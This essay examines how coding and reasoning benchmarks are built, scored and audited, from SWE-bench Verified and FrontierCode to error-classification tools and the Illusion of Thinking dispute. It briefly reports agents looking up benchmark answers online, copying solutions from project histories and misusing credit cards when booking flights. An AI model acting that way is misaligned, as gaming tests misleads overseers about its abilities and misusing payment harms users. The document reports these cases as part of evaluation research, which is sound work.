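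The target is the ability to repair real software, and fixing this fault is one of the tasks used to test it. For elicitation, the evaluator gives an agent the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the repair. The agent is a model inside a scaffold, which does the same job as Inspect's solver and typically lets the model search files, edit them and run commands. The agent produces a patch, a set of changes to the code.

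A program scores the patch by applying it and running two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. For this issue, it checks that `kernS` turns "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the right expression. The second set passes before and after the original repair, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. The patch gets credit only if it passes every test.

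SWE-bench Verified doesn't include error analysis, so someone who wants to know why an agent failed has to read the record of its run. The agent may have edited the wrong file, run out of turns, or written a good fix that the tests didn't allow for.

This last kind of failure is common because of where the tests come from. When programmers propose a change to a project on GitHub, in a pull request, they often include tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge the change into the official code. The tests only had to check that one repair, and nobody designed them to judge other ways of fixing the fault.

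### How OpenAI filtered the items

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track whether its models could act with dangerous autonomy, so scores that understated their abilities could be falsely reassuring. Some items were almost impossible. In one, the reported issue is that a setting called `copy` has no effect. The hidden test requires the program to show a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers agreed on in a later discussion, which the agent can't see.

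To find such items, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to check 1,699 of the problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on two questions: whether the issue was too vague, and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded a problem if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI excluded 68.3% in total. It chose the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified from the roughly 540 that remained.

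OpenAI said the new version more reliably tests whether models can solve real-world software issues. Most of the issues are small. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 more than an hour.

GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the filtered one. Part of this increase could come from a larger share of easy items in the filtered set. But scores also rose among items of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had mainly removed impossible items.

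The developers answered two questions about each item, both about whether it was unfair to a good solution. They could mention in a free-text box that a test was easy to cheat, but they didn't rate each item for this. In the SymPy example, a patch that recognised that one expression and returned the expected result would presumably pass.

### The scaffold

A model's score can vary greatly with the scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original items, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant text for the prompt, and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. A reader who saw only the first score would have concluded that GPT-4 could hardly repair software.

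The official SWE-bench website therefore has two rankings. The main one compares whole systems, whatever their scaffold, and the "Bash Only" one is meant to compare the models themselves. The same choice arose with prompts in HELM.

Scaffolds also change over time. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, notes a major upgrade to the group's scaffold in February 2026. A model tested after the upgrade may beat one tested earlier partly for that reason. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, checked its setup for a related benchmark by using OpenAI's own coding agent to reproduce the numbers OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Reproducing a published result is a good way to catch faults in the software, but it can't show that the setup is equally good for other companies' models.

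If each company enters its own model in its own scaffold, a ranking can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes a project that varies models, scaffolds and benchmarks separately. It covers nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. The project's software spreads the runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which shortens an evaluation from weeks to hours.

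In most of the runs that compared reasoning effort settings, higher effort lowered accuracy. An evaluator who chooses the highest setting to see a model at its best may therefore underestimate it. The result comes from 2025 models and may not hold for newer ones.

For coding, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard includes *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random selection of 50 items that costs less to run than the full benchmark. A score of 60% on 50 items has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so small differences between scaffolds may be due to chance.

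Kapoor and Stroebl also published the logs of all the runs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens. They used language models to search these logs for unusual behaviour. Some agents had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and some had misused credit cards when booking flights. An accuracy score can hide both problems, because an agent that finds the answers online may get full marks, and one that pays with the wrong card can still book the right flight.

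### Good patches that fail

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Progress had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 items that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each item, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

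| Fault | Share of the 138 items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular solution | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions |
| Wide tests, which check for more than the issue asks | 18.8% | The original repair fixed three faults, but the issue describes only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to items that were hard for o3, and comes to 82 items, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the items were flawed, because maintainers had accepted every original repair and three people had checked each item.

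Models pass some of those 82 items. If they couldn't, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the real project had added this parameter in about the same version.

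That is a sign of contamination. OpenAI found further signs when it got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some issues or their original repairs from memory. Contamination is especially harmful when tests are narrow, because the score then measures memory more than skill. A model that has memorized the original repair can use the name the test expects, while a better programmer who has never seen the repair will probably fail.

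OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks but, like Verified, takes its tests from the history of real projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken too. AI agents supervised by researchers found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, and human engineers in 34.1%.

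If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may come from lucky guesses or memory, and others from tests that check too little, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Models could also find the answer in the test environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

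### Poor patches that pass

Patches that a maintainer would reject can also pass the tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has studied this twice. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 real programming tasks, but when METR's staff reviewed some of the model's work by hand, none of it was ready to merge.

The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. Four of them, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The reviewers weren't told which patches came from a model.

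The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had been good enough the first time. METR therefore adjusts the models' results for the reviewers' strictness:

adjusted merge rate = share of patches accepted / 0.68

For example, if a model passes the tests on 60% of the items and maintainers accept its patches on 25%, the adjusted rate is 37%, and the gap shrinks from 35 points to 23. In METR's real averages, the gap was 35 points before the adjustment and 24 after. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests.

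The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches didn't properly fix the fault, and some broke other code. The tests should have caught both problems. Other patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. Working code and code that maintainers would want to keep are therefore different targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, which the original score largely doesn't measure.

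Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. Part of the gap may therefore be due to elicitation, even though the study changed only the scoring.

METR's maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They would have merged a failed patch for only one of the issues, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests could reject a correct solution. Both results could be right, because a patch that fails such a test may also have faults of its own. And with only 27 issues, the true share of issues with a mergeable failed patch could be almost 20%.

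### FrontierCode and mergeable code

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes in *Introducing FrontierCode* a benchmark that tests whether a maintainer would merge a model's work. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They grade the results with unit tests, rubrics and other checks, which cover correctness, style and the quality of the model's own tests.

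Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current version, released in October. Some of its criteria are "blocking", meaning that a patch has to meet them to get any credit:

score = 0, if the patch fails any blocking criterion

score = weighted share of the rubric that the patch satisfies, otherwise

This rule combines the strictness of exact match with partial credit. It also makes scores depend on the number of blocking criteria per task, which has risen by 43%. If a model met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all of ten criteria 60% of the time, but all of fourteen only 49% of the time. A model's score can therefore fall between versions even if no single requirement becomes harder.

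The new tasks are also larger. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Cognition ran eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
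| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst models grew from 11 points to 28, so the new version separates them better. In November, Anthropic reported a higher score of 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Cognition lists each model at the level of reasoning effort where it scored best. This avoids assuming that more effort is always better, but it may slightly overstate the models' scores, because the best of several results partly reflects luck.

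Most coding benchmarks give the model a detailed specification. FrontierCode's prompts are more like the informal requests programmers get at work, and the model has to work out the details they omit. If the prompt describes a fault in one part of the code and the same fault exists in a similar part, the model should fix both. Cognition calls this "thoroughness".

OpenAI's auditors objected to tests that check for things the issue doesn't mention, and Cognition comes close to this by deliberately including requirements that the prompt leaves out. The difference is whether a competent programmer could infer the requirement from the prompt and the existing code. Nobody could infer the exact wording of a warning, but a careful programmer might well look for a second copy of a bug. The benchmark depends on the maintainers' judgement in borderline cases.

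Cognition changed the reference solution from the one the project originally merged in 80% of the tasks. Reviewers often found special cases that the original solutions had overlooked, and in one instance an agent found a security hole. A maintainer's approval is therefore not a perfect standard either.

### Work graded by hand

Epoch AI moved even further from automatic tests by giving models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. They graded the models' work by the standards they apply to human work. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65%.

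In November Epoch AI tested newer versions. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

The 17-point difference is a reason not to choose a model by its index score, but it doesn't show that automatic grading caused the tie, because Epoch AI changed the tasks as well as the grading. An index can also hide differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. Two models with the same average could easily differ on a set of office tasks, however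 they are graded.

The small number of tasks is another reason for caution. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October test had six models and 11 tasks. With so few tasks, a model could gain 17 points on average by doing much better on three or four of them.

Hand grading also showed how the models fell short, which a percentage would not. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to replace the human graders with judge models yet, at least for this kind of work.

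### Comparing old and new scores

SWE-bench's successors changed different parts of the evaluation, so their scores are comparable with the old ones to different degrees.

| Successor | Target | Elicitation | Scoring | Error analysis | Comparable with earlier scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of the original items | Any scaffold | Same tests | Check for unfair items | Yes, if old runs are re-scored on the same items |
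| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 50 of the Verified items | Several scaffolds | Same tests | Search of the logs | Only for the same items and scaffold |
| METR's second study | 95 of the Verified items | Existing patches | Maintainers' decisions | Reasons for rejection | Yes, each patch has both grades |
| SWE-Bench Pro | New, longer tasks | Any scaffold | New tests of the same kind | Later audit by OpenAI | No |
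| FrontierCode 2.0 | Mergeable code | Less detailed prompts | Blocking criteria and rubric | Criteria grouped by type | No |
| Epoch AI's work test | Research and office work | Tools and background material | Grading by hand | Graders' observations | No |

METR's comparison is the most informative about scoring because the maintainers and the tests graded the same patches. For the other new benchmarks, the best available way to relate old and new scores is to run the same models on both versions, as Cognition did with FrontierCode. Of the 28 pairs among the eight models it tested, 24 are in the same order on both versions. The rankings agree fairly well, but one score can't be reliably converted into the other. SWE-2 beat Grok 4.7 by 2.4 points on the old version and lost to it by 4.7 points on the new one.

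## ErrorMap and other ways to classify failures

Reading failed answers by hand is informative but slow. Wei and colleagues read 45 of PaLM's wrong answers on GSM8K, while one run of a modern benchmark can produce thousands. Three recent methods automate most of the sorting. ErrorMap sorts wrong answers by the mistake they contain, EvalTree sorts items by the ability they require, and FailureScope sorts items by which models fail them.

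### ErrorMap, step by step

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) describe a method with four steps:

1. **Describe the failure.** A language model, the analyst, receives the question, the reference answer, the wrong response and up to three correct responses from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires and checks the response against each requirement, quoting evidence. It then picks the first major error, since later steps usually inherit it, and writes a summary and a short label.
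2. **Draw up categories.** The analyst reads a batch of labels and proposes categories with descriptions. It revises the list as more batches arrive.
3. **Assign the labels.** It puts each label in the category that fits best.
4. **Divide the categories.** It repeats steps 2 and 3 within each category to create subcategories.

In one of the paper's examples, a small Gemini model had to find all positive whole numbers that solve a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The three solutions are the orderings of 1, 10 and 10. The model found all three in its working but put only (1, 10, 10) on its final line. The analyst noted this and some gaps in the search, and labelled the failure "Incomplete solution set". The label is reasonable, but "badly presented answer" would fit too, and a grader that read the whole response might have accepted it.

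### What ErrorAtlas found

ErrorAtlas is a taxonomy of 17 error categories that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built by running ErrorMap on 35 datasets and 83 models. The datasets cover general reasoning, medicine, tables, code and tool use. The researchers sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all, and used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to analyze them. The work took about three hours.

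| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% |
| Misunderstood specification | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% |
| Computation error | 8.5% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% |
| Irrelevant content | 7.1% |
| Factual error | 5.7% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 5.0% |
| Counting error | 4.7% |
| Seven smaller categories and unclassified failures | 16.3% |

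Ashury-Tahan and colleagues were surprised that the most common category, leaving out something the question required, has received so little study. But some of these failures may have more to do with the benchmark items than with the model. Asked "what does tasmar contain", GPT-4o named the active drug, tolcapone, and explained what it treats. The reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients, such as talc, so the analyst recorded an omission. Many people who ask this would probably be satisfied with GPT-4o's answer.

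ErrorAtlas has no category for faulty items, although the paper mentions them as a cause of wrong answers. All 17 categories describe mistakes by the model. If a reference answer is wrong, as Gema and colleagues found for some MMLU questions, the analyst will probably blame the model.

On three hard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the mathematics test Omni-MATH, logical reasoning errors made up 35% of failures and computation errors 22%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that about 44% of the failures had little to do with reasoning. That figure includes computation and counting errors, but calculating correctly is arguably part of the target in an olympiad maths problem. Without those errors, the share falls to about 16%.

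The categories can also help people choose between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% higher on average than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash and made far fewer computation errors. A customer whose work involves little calculation might therefore not need the more expensive model.

### How reliable the labels are

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to check the analyst's work. It accepted 89% of the analyses behind ErrorAtlas. Given the assigned category and a random alternative, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This second test is easy because guessing would score 50% and the alternative is seldom similar to the assigned category. For example, "incomplete reasoning" and "missing required element" are hard to tell apart, but with 17 categories, when one is assigned, the other is the alternative only one time in 16.

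In a more demanding test, the researchers reworded the analyst's prompt and read 100 examples to compare the new labels with the old. In 45, one label covered part of what the other covered, in 30 the labels differed only in detail, and in 25 they described different errors. The broad categories were more stable. A new prompt and a larger sample reproduced 88% of them, but a smaller analyst with half the original sample reproduced only 52%.

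The best evidence for ErrorMap is that its results resemble a manual classification. MMLU-Pro sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand and attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation. ErrorMap gave a similar distribution when run on that benchmark alone. However, this comparison covers only one model on one benchmark.

The analyst also makes mistakes. One MMLU-Pro item quotes a 1931 speech in which Stalin says that Russia was beaten for being backward, and asks which later foreign policy decision this supports. The reference answer is the Warsaw Pact, but DeepSeek-V3 chose the launch of Sputnik. The analyst claimed that the model "never mentions the Warsaw Pact", but the response discusses the pact by name and rejects it. The analyst also attributed the error to a misreading of the speech, although Sputnik seems a defensible answer to a passage about backwardness. Seeing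 the reference answer may have led the analyst to look for reasons to support it.

A plausible explanation may also not be the real cause. In another example, a model answered that nine planes divide space into 166 regions, when the correct number was 48. The analyst's explanation is that the model used the formula for planes in general position, which gives the largest possible number of regions. For nine planes, that is:

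1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130

The wrong assumption alone therefore can't explain 166. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct reading of the response may miss what happened inside the model. If a model answers with a single letter, the analyst has no written reasoning to examine.

### EvalTree's weak branches

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the questions instead of the responses. A language model describes the ability that each question requires, and a second program converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar abilities have similar numbers. A clustering program then divides the questions into groups and keeps subdividing them until each group contains a single question. Finally, a language model names each larger group by summarising the smaller groups within it.

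The evaluator can then calculate a model's accuracy on each branch. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse shapes.

EvalTree reports a branch as weak only if its accuracy is significantly below a threshold that the evaluator chooses. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model scores 45% on a branch. A model whose true accuracy was 60% would do this badly about 13% of the time on 20 items, but only about 0.2% of the time on 100 items, so only the 100-item branch would count as weak. EvalTree also requires all the sizeable branches directly below to be weak, so that it doesn't report "algebra" when the model is weak only in abstract algebra. It doesn't correct the tests for the number of branches, so a large tree will produce some false alarms.

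Zeng and colleagues tested whether knowing the weaknesses was useful by generating training data aimed at them. This data raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as the same amount of general maths data did.

Knowing which branch a model does badly on doesn't explain why it failed. EvalTree found that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked below much weaker models on one branch of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The branch was supposedly about inclusive and ethical communication, but when the researchers read the items, they found many toxic requests, and voters had tended to prefer models that complied over ones that refused. The strong models ranked low because of how voters scored the answers, and had arguably behaved better.

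### FailureScope's shared failures

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups items mainly by which models pass them. The idea is that two questions that the same models fail may test the same weakness, even if one is about history and the other about code.

Saban collected 2,664 items from six benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU and MBPP (short Python exercises), and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models had failed. A program then grouped items with similar pass/fail results across 18 models, giving a little weight to the items' wording. Over half of the results were missing because 12 older models had been tested on only three of the benchmarks, so Saban filled the gaps with each model's average.

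This gave 25 groups, most of which mix items from several benchmarks. To test them, Saban left out one model at a time, built the groups from the other 17, and tried to rank the missing model's weak groups from a few of its results. Kendall's τ between the estimated and true rankings was 0.81 with 50 items spread over the groups, 0.64 with 50 spread over the benchmarks, and 0.34 with 50 chosen at random. With 100 items, spreading them over the benchmarks worked about as well as spreading them over the groups.

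The names of the groups are less reliable. GPT-5.4 named them after reading five examples from each. On an earlier version with 15 groups, a second model chose the same type of failure for 11 of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. The second model also rated only 55% of the sampled items as fitting their group's name.

Some of the failures look implausible, which is a more serious problem. All four leading models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, failed 453 of the 500 MBPP items and 356 of the 500 MMLU items, yet leading models already scored 86% or more on MMLU in 2024. On one group of questions about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% and the much older Llama-3 70B failed 7%. The older models' results came from an archived leaderboard that used different prompts and grading. A fault in the newer tests is a much more likely explanation than a real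 weakness in the models. These items make up 65% of the total, so many of the groups may reflect faults in the test more than weaknesses in the models.

| | ErrorMap | EvalTree | FailureScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sorts | Wrong responses | Items, by ability | Items, by which models fail them |
| What it needs | Questions, references and full responses | Questions and one model's grades | Many models' grades on the same items |
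| What it reports | Kinds of mistake | Abilities with low accuracy | Items that models fail together |
| Main weakness | Labels can change with the prompt | Doesn't examine the responses | Names often don't fit the items |

### Fixed categories or new ones

ErrorAtlas can also serve as a fixed list of error types. An evaluator can assign new failures to its 17 existing categories instead of drawing up new ones. This takes less work and allows comparisons over time. If the evaluator drew up new categories every year, an apparent fall in computation errors might only mean that the definition had changed.

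A fixed list of error categories may fit a particular benchmark badly. People attributed 35% of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro to missing knowledge, but under ErrorAtlas's categories, factual errors are only 3% of the failures on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH combined. The two figures cover different models and items, and olympiad maths requires few facts. Still, some gaps in knowledge were probably put in other categories, such as "incorrect identification".

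A fixed list can also miss failures that nobody expected. For example, Kapoor and Stroebl searched their logs and found agents looking for the benchmark online, a behaviour that few people would have thought to include as a category. Categories drawn from the data can include such behaviour if it is common enough to form a group.

Evaluators can combine the two by keeping a fixed list and regularly looking for new categories among the failures that don't fit. When they add a category, they need to relabel the old responses. They should also report the number of errors in each category, not just its share of the total. Suppose a model makes 200 errors, 20 of them in formatting, and its successor makes 50, 10 of them in formatting. The share of formatting errors has doubled from 10% to 20%, even though their number has halved.

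### The Illusion of Thinking

Error analysis was central to a dispute about whether reasoning models can reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and other models on four puzzles. They chose puzzles so that they could raise the difficulty one piece at a time and check every move with a simulator.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. A solution for N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

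Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles reached a certain size, which for the Tower of Hanoi was about eight or nine disks. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test. Writing out the largest Hanoi solutions would take more tokens than the models were allowed, and some responses in a replication included a statement that the model was stopping to avoid excessive length. River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the simulator counted every attempt as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that, with N pairs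 and a boat that holds k people, a solution exists only if k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did very well, but Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, removing Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They argued that output limits did not cause the remaining failures. Their best evidence was the position of the first wrong move, which with eight disks was typically around move 40 or 50 of 255. If a limit had cut the response short, the moves before the cutoff should have been correct.

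Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short. That may explain some incomplete lists, but it doesn't explain illegal moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that tried to put disk 5 on disk 3 at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle. It continued with invalid moves, and its output at move 63 stated that it had finished, although solving the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

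Another possible explanation is that the chance of a mistake grows with the number of moves, and the simulator accepts a solution only if every move is right. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a compounding-error model of this kind. The last column of the table assumes that a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The token counts use Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, and the limit was 64,000 tokens for most of the models.

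| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost zero |

Accuracy would collapse between five and ten disks even though the model's skill at single moves never changed, much as exact-match scoring produced sudden jumps on BIG-bench. In a long solution, the first error would come around move 100 on average, about where Shojaee and colleagues found it with ten disks. The fit isn't perfect, because Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks.

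Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random token choice caused the errors. They made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most likely token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out random choice as the cause, but a model's most likely move can also be wrong.

They also put a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, which didn't help. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a method rather than finding one. They report the same result for Checker Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places, but the method there was a general search that tries moves and backtracks, and following it may be no easier than solving the puzzle.

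The strongest remaining evidence for Apple's view is River Crossing with three pairs. This puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong around move four. Output limits, impossible items and a 1% error rate can't explain that. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few such puzzles in training.

Lawsen was right about the impossible items and the largest Hanoi puzzles, but the models also failed at solvable puzzles with plenty of room to answer, as Shojaee and colleagues said. Their suggestion of fundamental barriers has much weaker support, because it rests on a few models from early 2025 and a strict scoring rule. Lawsen's test, in which models wrote programs, doesn't refute that suggestion. Such programs are probably in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, and writing one is a different target from carrying out hundreds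 of steps without a mistake.

### Publishing results for each item

Shojaee and colleagues could answer their critics because they had a record of every move. Many benchmark results consist only of totals. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should publish the items with each model's response and score.

One use for such data is to calculate an item's discrimination, a standard statistic in educational testing:

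discrimination of an item = correlation between models' scores on it and their total scores on all the other items

A good item has high discrimination because strong models pass it more often than weak ones. A value near or below zero suggests that the item may be flawed. If the answer key is wrong, for example, strong models lose the point while some weak ones get it by luck. Jiang and colleagues calculated discrimination for 567 MMLU items using 66 models. One item had a value of 0.84, but on others, models that did better on the rest of the test did worse. MMLU-Pro had far fewer such items, though some remained after its expert review.

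The data can also reveal a confounder. In one set of simple deduction puzzles, the model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and has to say what Emily is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 of these items by how models scored, and the groups largely matched the animal in the correct answer. Some models may have tended to answer "wolf" regardless of the puzzle.

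Jiang and colleagues are building OpenEval to make such checks easier. The collection has more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets, with over 8 million responses. Most of these come from HELM and a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had already released them.

The main objection is that published test items can leak into training data. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favours whoever owns the data, and that openness helps more researchers detect contamination. But detecting a leak doesn't restore the benchmark. Benchmark makers could instead publish every model's grade on every item and withhold the items' text until they retire them. Outsiders could then calculate each item's discrimination and look for items that the same models fail, but they couldn't use ErrorMap or EvalTree until the text was released.
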